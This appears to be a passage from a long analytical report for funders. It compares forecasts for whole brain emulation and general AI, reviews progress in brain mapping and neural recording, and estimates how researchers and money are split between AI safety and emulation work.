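A few years later, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed AI specialists for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2014). Of the 549 people they contacted in 2012 and 2013, 170 replied. When asked which research approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence, 29 per cent of respondents chose whole brain emulation. They could choose several approaches, so this figure is not the probability that emulation comes first. Among respondents who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence, 46 per cent chose emulation, but none of the most-cited AI researchers who replied did.

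Sandberg estimated when whole brain emulation might arrive using a model that requires enough computing power at a price some project can afford, a scanner that can image a whole brain, and enough neuroscience to turn the images into an emulation. He ran the model 100,000 times, drawing values for each requirement at random. The level of detail an emulation needs varied between runs, as did the computing budget, which ranged from $1 million to $1 billion. Serious work on scanning began at some point in the following thirty years. Emulation arrived when the last requirement was met. The median date was 2064, and half the dates fell between 2053 and 2080. Only 2.4 per cent of the successful runs finished before 2040.

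All these dates assume that emulation arrives eventually. In a fifth of the model's runs it never did, because computers stopped improving too soon, so the overall chance of emulation by 2064 is 40 per cent rather than 50. An earlier version, which used different data on computing, had an earlier median of 2059, but 51 per cent of its runs never succeeded, so its chance of emulation by that year was only about 25 per cent. Neither version allows for the possibility that emulation is impossible in principle.

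In *Computing cost floor soon*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson objected that Sandberg's model makes the cost of computing fall to a permanent floor by about 2040. Sandberg's later version includes a variant without a floor, which gives a median date of 2115 for emulation. Removing the floor moves the forecast half a century later because the new curve follows the slower long-run trend in computing instead of the faster progress after 2000. Sandberg calls the inputs his own guesses, and the model is most useful for showing which of them affect the forecast.

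Neuroscientists expect a longer wait. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) surveyed 312 of them between August and October 2024. It defined an emulation as a digital brain that responds just as the original would, and asked for the years by which respondents were 10, 50 and 90 per cent confident that one would exist.

| Species | 10 per cent | 50 per cent | 90 per cent |
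|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans*, a small worm | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The dates for humans are coarse because respondents chose from a list that jumped from 2095 to 2125. Only 7 per cent of the conference attendees contacted and 12 per cent of the memory specialists replied, so people who take the subject seriously may be over-represented.

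Forecasters on Metaculus, an online platform where volunteers give probabilities for future events, expect emulation sooner. In October 2025, the median answer from 173 forecasters to Metaculus' *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019) was November 2073, with a range of 2042 to 2207. Many forecasters presumably expected advanced AI to speed up the work, whereas the neuroscientists may have been thinking of neuroscience as it is now.

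Max Schons, who led the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, suggests an even earlier date in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, with a first human emulation in the late 2040s at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. This assumes an optimistic budget and earlier success with a brain of under a million neurons, and he adds that it could take 20 to 50 years longer. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* interprets his estimate as describing a generic human brain with fixed connections, which could not learn and would not be any particular person. That would be a much less demanding target than the one the neuroscientists had in mind.

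### Forecasts of AI

The definitions vary at least as much for AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, reviews the main forecasting methods. It cites two questions from AI Impacts' 2023 survey, which drew 2,778 responses from researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its own panel in April and May 2026 for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Metaculus has separate questions on "weakly general" and "general" AI, with about 1,800 and 1,900 forecasters respectively. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* reproduces the criteria from Metaculus's "general" AI question.

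| Forecast | What AI must do | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Make every occupation fully automatable | 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | Outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 |
| Metaculus, autumn 2026, weakly general | Pass a set of tests including a conversation, a school exam and a video game | September 2027 |
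| Metaculus, autumn 2026, general | Pass harder tests, including a two-hour conversation with judges trying to expose it, and a robotics task | November 2030 |

The institute's median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. The panel's median probability for that was 80 per cent, so its overall chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40 per cent. The superforecasters, who have strong forecasting records, gave 2047. The institute thinks recent benchmark results show that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

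The two AI Impacts dates are hard to reconcile. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every job. Yet respondents put machines that outperform people at every task only 24 years away, and full automation of labour 93 years away. Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap to the time it takes an economy to adopt new technology, but the survey told respondents to consider what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt. Hanson noticed a similar inconsistency in earlier surveys and took it as a reason to distrust the shorter estimates, though it could equally be a reason to distrust the longer ones.

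Both dates had moved closer since AI Impacts' survey a year earlier, by 13 and 48 years. Metaculus' forecasts have moved in both directions. The median for its question *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020) was April 2030 in February 2025, June 2033 by late October, and November 2030 a year after that. A funder that followed the median closely would have changed its plans twice and ended up roughly where it started.

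Hanson's estimate of at least a century looks much weaker than it did in 2019, although it could still prove right. Bergal (2019) contrasted it with the 50 years or so that AI researchers then gave, and thought his longer estimate explained much of his disagreement with people who worked on AI risk. Researchers' estimates have since fallen further below his. AI systems have also improved quickly on long tasks, most of them in software. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates how long a task can take a skilled human before a system's success rate falls to 50%. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023. By May 2026 METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, about the limit of what its tasks can measure.

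In their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project estimate that this measure doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. If that continues, AI systems will progress from 16-hour tasks to tasks of a full working month in a little over a year. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should revise the assumptions behind longer timelines once AI can complete software projects of several weeks on its own. Such steady improvement fits Hanson's view that progress comes in many small steps, though he seems to have been wrong about how fast they would come.

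### Which comes first, and does the work still matter?

If we fit a long-tailed curve to Metaculus' dates for general AI and treat Sandberg's dates for emulation as independent of them, emulation has roughly a 5 per cent chance of coming before AI. Nearly all of that chance comes from futures in which AI takes decades longer than forecasters expect. But the dates are not independent, because a war or a long shortage of computer chips that delayed AI would probably delay emulation too.

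Metaculus forecasters have also estimated the chance that mind uploading will come before AGI. In autumn 2026, 92 of them put it at 0.5 per cent. A year earlier, 434 had given 1 per cent on Metaculus' *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route to human-level digital intelligence?* (2016). According to the rules in Metaculus' *Brain Emulation Produces First Human AI*, this question resolves as ambiguous if neither technology exists by 2060, so it leaves out later dates, when emulation has its best chance. Daniel Eth, a co-author of *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century* (2014), gave emulation about a 3 per cent chance of coming first, but only about 1 per cent of coming first by 2053. He was commenting on Manifold's *Conditional on no AGI, will a human brain be uploaded before 2053?*, a small play-money market. It put the chance at 38 per cent,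 far above the neuroscientists' figure, but so few people traded on it that it deserves little weight.

Hanson's own figure was much higher. Sandberg's review of *The Age of Em* quotes him as expecting the book's analysis to be useful in at least 30 per cent of futures if its main assumptions hold, and in at least 10 per cent overall. If the analysis is useless when the assumptions fail, those figures imply about a one in three chance that the assumptions hold, including the assumption that emulation comes first.

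A survey by Caviola and Saad comes closest to comparing the paths directly. In February and March 2025, 67 experts gave probabilities for what type of system the first digital mind, meaning a computer system with subjective experience, would be. The median was 50 per cent for machine learning, 15 for a brain simulation, 10 for some other system and 20 for no digital mind ever being created. But if AI turned out not to be conscious, a brain simulation could be the first digital mind even if it arrived long after AI had transformed the world. The 15 per cent is therefore relevant to a funder concerned with the welfare of digital minds, but it is much too high as an estimate of the chance that brain simulation will transform the world before AI does.

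What a funder needs to know is the chance that emulation will arrive while earlier work on it can still affect what happens. Let F be the chance that emulation comes before AI, and S the chance that it comes after AI but soon enough for earlier work to be of some use. Let d be the share of the work's value that survives AI's arrival. The probability to use in the allocation rule is then

F + d × S.

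Metaculus forecasters put the chance that uploading will happen before AGI or within five years after it at 4.5 per cent, up from 1 per cent in November 2025. If five years is the right window, this splits into 0.5 per cent for F and 4 per cent for S. With d at one half, the relevant probability is 2.5 per cent.

The next table compares this figure with the alternatives. It assumes equal stakes and a 95 per cent chance that AI arrives while work on it still matters. Both technologies can arrive, so the probabilities need not add up to 100 per cent.

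| Chance used for emulation | Probability | Emulation's share, logarithmic returns | Emulation's share, square-root returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AGI | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.003% |
| Up to five years after AGI, later arrival counting half | 2.5% | 2.6% | 0.07% |
| Up to five years after AGI, counting in full | 4.5% | 4.5% | 0.2% |
| By 2125 | 50% | 34% | 22% |

Under logarithmic returns, a funder that used the neuroscientists' forecast for 2125 would give emulation a third of its budget, mostly to prepare for futures in which AI had arrived long before. It is harder to settle whether emulation should get 0.5 or 4.5 per cent, because that depends on how much of the work AI systems could redo.

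The estimate of about a year in *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* assumes that someone pays for a crash programme, so it does not necessarily mean that 4.5 per cent is too low. According to the memo, emulations would probably cost far more than AI systems for the same mental work, so there may be little commercial reason to build one quickly.

For AI, the risk is that the technology arrives before the research is finished. Metaculus' median forecast implies that a five-year project on general AI starting in late 2026 would more likely than not finish after general AI arrives.

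Published forecasts for the other paths are scarcer, though a funder can sometimes do without them. Metaculus forecasters give a 75 per cent chance of general AI by October 2036, when children born through embryo selection in 2026 would be only about ten. The chance that those children become researchers before AI arrives must therefore be well below one in four. The AI forecast sets no comparable limit on brain-computer interfaces or molecular manufacturing, which could in principle advance quickly.

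### What the surveys cannot show

Few people know enough about several paths to compare them. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation. The neuroscientists gave no dates for AI, and AI Impacts' respondents gave none for emulation. Caviola and Saad asked about both, but they recruited partly through groups that study digital minds and warn that their sample probably over-represents people who consider such minds plausible or important.

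The wording of a question affects even careful respondents. The experts in Caviola and Saad's survey gave a median 73 per cent chance that digital minds will ever exist, which implies a 27 per cent chance that they never will, but the median for "never" was 20 per cent when it was one of four options. Sarma and colleagues report that different ways of asking for the date of the same AI milestone can shift the answer by ten to fifteen years. They also find that people with similar training in the same organisation often reach very different conclusions from the same data, so better wording would not remove all the disagreement.

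The small probabilities that matter most for emulation are also impossible to check. Suppose one forecaster gives emulation a 1 per cent chance of coming first and another gives it 5 per cent. If AI comes first, the first forecaster will have given that result a 99 per cent chance and the second 95 per cent, so the result is barely any evidence about who was better calibrated. It would take about 73 independent questions like this, all resolving the same way, to favour the first forecaster by 20 to 1. Yet under square-root returns, a funder that believed the second forecaster would spend about 27 times as much on emulation as one that believed the first.

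Forecasts also depend on how much money each path already receives. Caviola and Saad's experts said that current investment influenced their answers about the first digital mind more than their views on which systems could be conscious did. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* says that spending on the scale of AI's would bring emulation meaningfully closer. Forecasters give emulation such a small chance partly because they expect funders to keep neglecting it. An ordinary donor can take that neglect as given, but a funder large enough to change the field's budget needs to ask forecasters what would happen if the budget changed.

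## Technical progress in brain emulation and other alternatives to AI

Researchers can check forecasts for emulation against laboratory results, because they can measure progress on each task separately. They have to map a brain's wiring, record its activity, work out how each cell and connection behaves, and run the resulting model on a computer. The table gives the best results that Zanichelli and colleagues found for five animals. An exabyte is a million terabytes, and a zettabyte is a thousand exabytes.

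| Animal | Neurons | Largest wiring map | Most neurons recorded at once | Storage for a full scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | Whole nervous system | About 150 | 4–12 terabytes |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, tracing unfinished | Over 70,000 | About 15 terabytes |
| Adult fruit fly | 140,000 | Whole brain | Tens of thousands | 80 terabytes |
| Mouse | 70 million | 0.2% of the brain | About 1 million | 1 exabyte |
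| Human | 86 billion | 0.00007% of the brain | About 100 | 2–2.8 zettabytes |

### Mapping the wiring

A *connectome* is a map of all the neurons in a brain and of the synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. Technicians make one by using an electron microscope to photograph slices of tissue tens of nanometres thick. Software traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people then correct its mistakes, which is called proofreading. A nerve fibre only a millimetre long can run through 50,000 images, and a tracing mistake in any of them can attach it to the wrong cell.

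Researchers in Cambridge took 15 years to trace the 300 or so neurons of the worm C. elegans by hand, and published the result in 1986. In 2018, another team needed an average of 11.2 hours to reconstruct each fly neuron. FlyWire, which published the connectome of an adult female fly's brain in 2024, cut proofreading to about 19 minutes per neuron. Proofreading the whole brain, which has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, still took 33 person-years.

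In September 2026, the Janelia Research Campus and Google announced a finished map of a male fly, according to IBTimes Australia's *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain*. It includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, which carries the brain's commands to the body. The map has more than 300 million synapses, six times FlyWire's total, presumably because the two projects counted them differently.

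The largest mouse map comes from MICrONS, a consortium that published a map of a cubic millimetre of visual cortex in 2025. The sample contains about 120,000 neurons, nearly as many as a fly's brain, and software detected 523 million synapses. But by January 2025 people had proofread only about 1,700 of the axons, the long fibres that carry a neuron's output, so the wiring is much less certain than the fly's. The consortium had also filmed the activity of about 75,000 neurons in the living mouse's visual cortex, and very few other datasets combine wiring and activity from the same animal.

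The largest human sample is about the same size. Reviewers spent more than three and a half hours correcting each neuron, and the first release contained 104 proofread cells out of roughly 16,000.

### Recording activity

Researchers use recordings from living brains to set a model's parameters and to check what it does. Zanichelli and colleagues know of no animal in which anyone has recorded more than 90 per cent of the neurons at once.

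Researchers usually record neural activity with calcium imaging, which uses proteins that glow when a neuron is active. For ZAPBench, a zebrafish dataset published in 2025, researchers filmed over 70,000 neurons about once a second for two hours. The activity of the fastest neurons in a zebrafish larva changes about a hundred times too quickly for this method to follow. Proteins that respond directly to voltage are faster, and one group has used them to film 25,000 to 33,000 zebrafish neurons more than 200 times a second, though it has so far presented data from only one fish.

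Light scatters before it gets very deep into larger brains, so microscopes can pick out single cells only in the top 1 to 1.5 millimetres of a mouse's brain. The record is about a million neurons filmed twice a second. Recording all 70 million neurons 200 times a second would take 7,000 times that capacity. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that recording capacity has grown about a hundredfold since 2008, while *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (State of Brain Emulation Report, 2025) gives a slower long-run rate of about fivefold per decade. Closing the gap would take 33 years at the faster rate or 55 at the slower one, even if scattering were no obstacle. Anyone who wants to emulate a mouse sooner will have to infer most of its brain activity from the brain's structure.

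### Why a wiring diagram is not an emulation

A connectome shows how many synapses join two neurons. Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that a connectome does not show how strong or fast each synapse is, or the electrical properties that determine when a neuron fires. Electron microscope images also reveal little about neuromodulators, chemicals that change how whole circuits respond.

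The worm shows how much these gaps matter. Its connectome was mapped forty years ago, yet the best models reproduce only a few of its behaviours. BAAIWorm, published in 2024, simulates 136 of its neurons in detail, along with a body and surroundings, and can move towards a chemical in a realistic zigzag. An article from the State of Brain Emulation Report quotes sceptics who complain that there is "still no convincing digital worm", but says researchers now have much richer data than when the early projects began.

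Some of that data helps explain why the wiring was not enough. In 2023, Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons in the worm's head one at a time and watched how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. Signals often took routes that one would not predict from the connectome, because neurons also communicate by releasing molecules outside their synapses.

Researchers could try to measure the effect of every neuron on every other, but a fly has nearly 20 billion pairs to test. Only about 0.01 per cent of them share a synapse, so Pospisil and colleagues propose testing just those pairs, about two million in all. This assumes that neurons without a shared synapse hardly affect one another, and the worm results cast doubt on that.

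A neural network can also learn to predict brain activity from earlier activity, without data on how the neurons are connected. Simeon and colleagues trained one on recordings from 284 worms, and it could predict about 14 seconds ahead (20 steps of 0.7 seconds). Extending that to two minutes would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. Even then, the network would only imitate the worm's brain, as a language model trained on a diary imitates its writer.

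### What the fly models have shown

Philip Shiu and colleagues published the best-known model of a whole fly brain in 2024. It contains about 127,400 neurons from the FlyWire connectome, each of which adds up its inputs, gradually loses charge, and fires when the total reaches a threshold. All the neurons have the same electrical properties, and the strength of a connection depends only on its number of synapses and on whether the sending neuron is excitatory or inhibitory.

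The team adjusted a single number, which scales every connection in the brain. They set it so that stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons made the neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts fire at about 80 per cent of its maximum rate. They then compared 164 of the model's predictions about feeding and grooming with experiments, and 91 per cent were correct.

This result is striking for such a crude model and suggests that wiring determines a good deal of what these circuits do. But feeding and grooming are among the best-understood fly behaviors, and the model's neurons stay silent until stimulated, whereas a living brain is always active. Shiu also has a financial interest in the approach. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025), which he co-authored, discloses that he holds equity in Eon Systems, a start-up that builds on the model.

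In March 2026, Eon connected the model to a simulated body and announced the "world's first embodiment of a whole-brain emulation that produces multiple behaviors", as quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body*. Digitaltoo's *La mosca virtual con cerebro real* (2026) describes how it works. Every 15 milliseconds, the software turns events such as touching food into currents in the model's sensory neurons, and a separate model supplies vision. A few output neurons then control the body. One pair controls turning, another type controls forward speed and a third extends the mouthparts.

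FlyWire leaves out the nerve cord, which coordinates a fly's legs, so other software has to convert walking commands into leg movements. Eon had not released the link between brain and body when The Decoder published *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, so outsiders could not check how much of the behaviour came from the connectome.

The male fly's connectome prompted many amateur demonstrations in September 2026, in which virtual flies played video games and traded bitcoin. Mineault examined the source code wherever he could find it. Most of the demonstrations did not run a full loop from the senses to movement. The developer of one, in which a fly plays the rhythm game Beat Saber, said that the fly was overtrained on a single track and could not play others. Some projects trained a flexible controller on top of the connectome, and that controller could have produced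 most of the behavior itself.

### Testing a claim of emulation

Zanichelli and colleagues say that, at a minimum, an emulation must include nearly all of the brain's neurons, an accurate connectome and different cell types, and must run at the timescale on which neurons fire. A model can meet this standard and still be inaccurate. Shiu's model has about 91 per cent of the fly brain's neurons, which is enough for the 90 per cent threshold in Zanichelli and colleagues' full report but not for the 95 per cent threshold in the online version. It also hardly distinguishes between cell types.

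Better evidence would come from predicting behaviour or neural activity that the developers had not used to fit the model. The strongest tests check whether interfering with the brain and the model in the same way has the same effect. If silencing a certain neuron stops a real fly from turning, silencing its copy should stop the virtual fly from turning. Reproducing normal activity is weaker evidence, because very different parameter settings can produce the same activity.

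Anyone with the code could also run an easy control by shuffling the connections and trying again. If the virtual fly plays Beat Saber just as well with scrambled wiring, the connectome was not responsible for its success. Lappalainen and colleagues ran a similar test on a model of the fly's visual system and found that the model depended strongly on having the right connections and correct information about which ones were inhibitory.

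### From fly to mouse to human

Computing power is no longer the main obstacle to brain emulation. Researchers have already simulated 86 billion simple neurons, as many as a human brain has, though without a human connectome to copy. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a mouse model with simple neurons needs 1 to 2 terabytes of memory, which would fit on four to seven of the largest AI chips available in 2025. They estimate that a human model needs 1 to 3 petabytes, or about 3,500 to 10,400 such chips. AI companies already run larger clusters, although an emulation would also need very fast connections between the chips.

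Mapping is a bigger expense. The cost per neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm connectome to roughly $100 in recent zebrafish projects. At $100, a mouse connectome would cost $7 billion and a human one $8.6 trillion. The State of Brain Emulation Report uses budget thresholds of $1 billion for a mouse and $100 billion for a human, which would require costs of about $14 and $1.16 per neuron. It projects a cost of about $1 by 2030.

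Most of the savings would have to come from proofreading. Asimov Press cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200 million to $300 million and proofreading it a further $7 billion to $21 billion. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, AI has since cut the cost of proofreading cubic-millimetre samples to about the cost of imaging them. If that held for the whole brain, a mouse connectome would cost around half a billion dollars.

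E11 Bio is trying to avoid much of the proofreading by giving neurons different combinations of 18 proteins. These combinations act as barcodes, so software can match two pieces of the same neuron even if the tissue between them is damaged. In a small sample of mouse hippocampus, this made automatic tracing eight times as accurate.

Imaging a human brain would be a huge task even if proofreading cost nothing. Twenty of the fastest electron microscopes would need about four years to image a mouse brain. At the same speed, a human brain would take between 24,000 and 190,000 microscope-years, depending on the resolution. Zanichelli and colleagues put the price of an advanced instrument at $0.5 million to $10 million. Even at the lowest price, the microscopes needed to finish in one year would cost $12 billion to $95 billion.

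A cheap human connectome therefore probably depends on a faster method. One candidate is expansion microscopy, in which researchers swell brain tissue in a gel until a light microscope can resolve synapses. In 2025, one team used it to image about a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex in enough detail to trace all the neurons, which took six and a half hours.

The main bottleneck is the shortage of data on how living neurons behave, which neither better microscopes nor cheaper proofreading would remove. Zanichelli and colleagues suggest learning the rules by which structure determines activity in small animals, where researchers can measure both, and then applying those rules to mammals. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* estimates that emulating a brain of under a million neurons would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars and could be done within the decade.

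Successfully emulating a fly would be only modest evidence that human emulation was close. A mouse brain has 500 times as many neurons as a fly's and 10,000 times the volume, and a human brain has 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse's. The rules that work for a fly may also not carry over to mammals. As Mineault points out, a fly's wiring is much the same from one individual to the next and accounts for most of what its circuits do, whereas learning shapes far more of the mammalian cortex. An emulation of a particular person would have to reproduce the effects of that learning.

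### Enhancement, interfaces and molecular manufacturing

Some companies already offer to rank embryos by genetic scores for intelligence, which add up the small effects of many variants. Suppose a score accounts for 10 per cent of the variation in IQ across a population. Embryos with the same parents differ less than unrelated people do, so the highest-scoring of ten would, on average, exceed the average embryo by only about five IQ points.

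Larger gains would require much better scores, safe editing of many genes at once, or repeated rounds of selection using eggs and sperm grown from stem cells. Researchers have bred mice from such eggs, but nobody has shown that the method is safe for people. No drug produces a large and lasting gain in adult intelligence.

Brain-computer interfaces have advanced further. Neuralink's N1 implant has 1,024 electrodes on 64 flexible threads. By 2025 its first three users, all paralysed, had used it for a combined 4,900 hours and were averaging six and a half hours a day. In one user, some threads pulled out of position after surgery, and the company had to adjust its software to compensate.

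Paralysed people using the N1 implant have controlled a cursor at up to 8 bits per second. An ordinary typist, at 40 words a minute on 27 keys, produces about 16 by a similar count. A transformative interface would have to be far faster, and would probably also have to send information into the brain. Nobody has shown that such an interface would help a healthy person think.

Molecular manufacturing is the furthest from a working demonstration. Physicists have moved single atoms with the tip of a microscope since 1989, and chemists have folded DNA into chosen shapes and built molecules with moving parts. Living cells assemble proteins one unit at a time, so molecular machines that build things are possible. But no one has yet built a machine that can make a wide range of products, or enough copies of one to make a useful amount. A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²² atoms. A machine that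 placed a million atoms a second would take 1.6 billion years to assemble a gram, and doing it in a day would need about 600 billion machines.

### The contrast with AI

AI has advanced much faster than brain emulation. In METR's independent measurements, the length of task that AI systems can complete grew more than 250-fold in about three years, between GPT-4 and the early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Neural recording took 17 years to improve a hundredfold. The two figures measure different things, so they do not show how close either technology is to transforming the world. They are consistent with the fact that AI developers can test many ideas on a computer within days, while neuroscientists have to wait for animals, tissue and the proofreading of brain maps.

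### AI as an accelerator of the other paths

MacAskill and Moorhouse base their prediction of a century of progress in a decade on a comparison of growth rates. Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year. In 2025 they estimated that the total cognitive work done by AI was growing more than 500 times as fast, because of more computing power, better algorithms and better ways of using trained models.

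Growth in AI's research effort makes little difference to the total while AI does only a small part of the research. Suppose, for illustration, that AI contributes 1 per cent as much research effort as people do, and that its contribution grows tenfold every year. Total effort then rises by 14 per cent in the first year and 83 per cent in the second, and grows more than fivefold in the third. Slow progress in brain emulation today is therefore weak evidence that progress will still be slow after AI can do most kinds of research.

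Extra research by AI only speeds up the parts of a project that depend on thinking or computing. If experiments that AI cannot shorten take up half of a project's time, even unlimited AI research can only halve the total. In brain emulation, tracing neurons is already mostly a computing problem, and a funder can shorten imaging by buying more microscopes. But researchers also need to learn the rules by which synapses change, and they cannot observe a month of those changes in less than a month.

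AI would also affect the other paths unevenly. It might find better genetic scores within weeks, but children selected using them would still take decades to grow up. Molecular manufacturing could advance much faster, since much of the design work is simulation. MacAskill and Moorhouse include nanotechnology among the dangers that rapid progress might bring.

This affects a funder's promotional grants most. If AI brings a century of progress in a decade, research will move at ten times its present speed. A grant that saves emulation researchers five years of work at today's pace would then bring emulation forward by only about six months, if AI arrives before they would have done that work. Software for tracing neurons would lose its value fastest, because AI could soon write something better. Long recordings from living animals would keep more of their value, because AI could not produce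 them much faster.

Work on the consequences of these technologies can remain useful for longer than technical work, because decisions may not speed up along with the research. To illustrate the problem, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a century in which technology advances as usual but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. They would start on power-sharing agreements and reforms of slow institutions before AI can help, and they want work on the rights of digital beings to begin early.

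The studies most worth funding now are therefore those that inform decisions by slow institutions. Suppose a legislature needs five years to settle the legal status of emulated people. If it starts only when AI arrives, and the first emulation follows a year later, emulated people will spend four years without settled rights.

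## Where researchers and money go now, and what neglectedness shows

In 2016, Robin Hanson defended his work on emulation by comparing how much attention each scenario received with how likely it was. Book and Sword quotes his estimate that AI built from ordinary code, including machine learning, received "at least one hundred times as much attention" as emulation. He very much doubted that such AI was a hundred times as likely to come first, so he thought too few people were studying emulation. In *How much should we spread out across future scenarios?*, Sandberg restated the comparison as a headcount, saying that perhaps a hundred times as many people were working on standard AI. This changed the comparison, because Hanson meant how much each scenario was studied, and most people who work on AI are building it.

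Hanson soon retracted his broader claim that thinkers should spread their effort more evenly than in proportion to the probabilities, but this comparison still holds. If returns to effort are logarithmic, effort should be proportional to probability, so a hundred-to-one split in favor of AI is too uneven if AI is less than a hundred times as likely as the alternative.

### Testing the hundred-to-one ratio

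The reasoning behind the 1/η rule gives a simple test. Suppose AI and emulation have equal stakes and are equally tractable, so that the same amount of effort would achieve as much on either. The next unit of effort then does more good on emulation if

pₑ ÷ pₐ > (aₑ ÷ aₐ)^η,

where pₑ and pₐ are the probabilities of the two scenarios and aₑ and aₐ are the effort each already receives.

Hanson's figures for *The Age of Em* imply that emulation has about a one in three chance of arriving first. If ordinary AI accounts for the other two thirds, emulation is half as likely as AI and easily passes the test for any plausible η. Forecasters on Metaculus think emulation is far less likely. Based on their answers, the table uses 0.5 per cent for emulation arriving before AI, or 2.5 per cent if arrival within five years after AI is given half weight. For AI, the table uses a 95 per cent chance of arriving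 while work on it still matters.

| Steepness | Emulation's chance must exceed this fraction of AI's | Value of next unit on emulation relative to AI, at 2.5% | The same, at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| η = 1/2 | 1/10 | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| η = 1 | 1/100 | 2.6 | 0.53 |
| η = 2 | 1/10,000 | 263 | 53 |

A hundred-to-one split gives emulation too much on either forecast if returns are square-root, and far too little if η is 2. With logarithmic returns, the answer depends on how much emulation matters if it arrives shortly after AI. It also depends heavily on the assumption of equal stakes. If work on AI were three times as important, the 2.6 would fall to 0.88, and the next unit of effort would do more good on AI.

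### Counting people and money

The ratio itself needs updating, and it differs widely between study, protective work and promotion.

In 2025, the equivalent of about 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety, up from about 400 in 2022. Roughly 600 of them did technical research, such as testing models for dangerous abilities, and 500 worked on policy, governance and advocacy. These figures are estimates for 113 organisations, based largely on their websites. For institutes that also study other subjects, the estimates rely on guesses about what share of the staff works on AI safety, and some of those guesses are probably too high. However, the true total is probably higher than 1,100, because the estimates leave out several Chinese groups and many academics who work on safety without belonging to a safety organisation.

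Safety researchers at AI companies are especially hard to count from outside. The same estimates put only 85 technical safety researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI combined, which is almost certainly an undercount. Olson (2026) guessed in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred.

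Most of these people do protective work. Only about 40 of the 1,100 belong to groups that mainly forecast AI or study how its arrival might unfold. If half of the policy and governance staff do similar analysis, the number studying AI scenarios is closer to 250.

Spending on safety is rising quickly. Coefficient Giving alone expected to commit at least $1 billion in 2026, or about $900,000 for each of the 1,100 people in the field, so either the money will be spent over several years or the field will have to grow. Safety spending is still tiny compared with spending on AI development, which *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* puts in the hundreds of billions of dollars a year. OpenAI alone had about 3,000 employees in 2025, up from about 300 in 2021.

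Nearly all the effort on emulation is promotional. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work on emulation, or fewer than 5,000 if related work in neuroscience, hardware and software is included. A summary from the same project, *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance*, describes the people focused specifically on emulation as few enough to fit in one workshop room, which suggests the number is well below 500.

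The 2026 memo's guess is that emulation receives low tens of millions of dollars a year. It also describes a billion dollars as 10 to 50 times current annual spending, which implies $20 million to $100 million. Public money is harder to assign to emulation. The State of Brain Emulation Report puts worldwide spending on basic neuroscience at about $0.5 billion a year over the past twenty years, spread across many small academic grants. That total must rest on a narrow definition of basic neuroscience, since the US National Institutes of Health alone spends far more on brain research. Little of the money is for emulation, though some of the resulting maps and recordings will be useful for it.

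Very few people study what emulation would do to society or how to make it go well. Zanichelli and colleagues leave ethical and social questions out of their report. The project's list of things to fund, with budgets from $100,000 to more than $10 billion, includes microscopes, prizes, a venture fund and a study of potential markets, but nothing on the legal status of emulations or the security of the computers that would run them. A rough guess is that the equivalent of five people work full-time on study and another five on protection, but either number could easily be wrong by a factor of three.

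| Kind of effort | AI | Emulation | Rough ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | 40 to 250 people | Perhaps 5 people | 8 to 50 |
| Protective | 850 to 1,060 people | Perhaps 5 people | About 200 |
| Promotional | Hundreds of billions of dollars a year | $20 million to $100 million a year | At least 2,000 |

The people advancing the other paths are even harder to count, because most of them have other aims. Companies develop brain implants to help paralysed patients, fertility clinics offer embryo screening to parents, and chemists who build molecular machines are rarely trying to make a general-purpose factory. All of this work still promotes the technologies. A count of people "working on" one of these paths depends mostly on which related fields are included, as with emulation, where including them changes the count tenfold. Studies of these technologies' effects on the world are probably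 about as scarce as studies of emulation.

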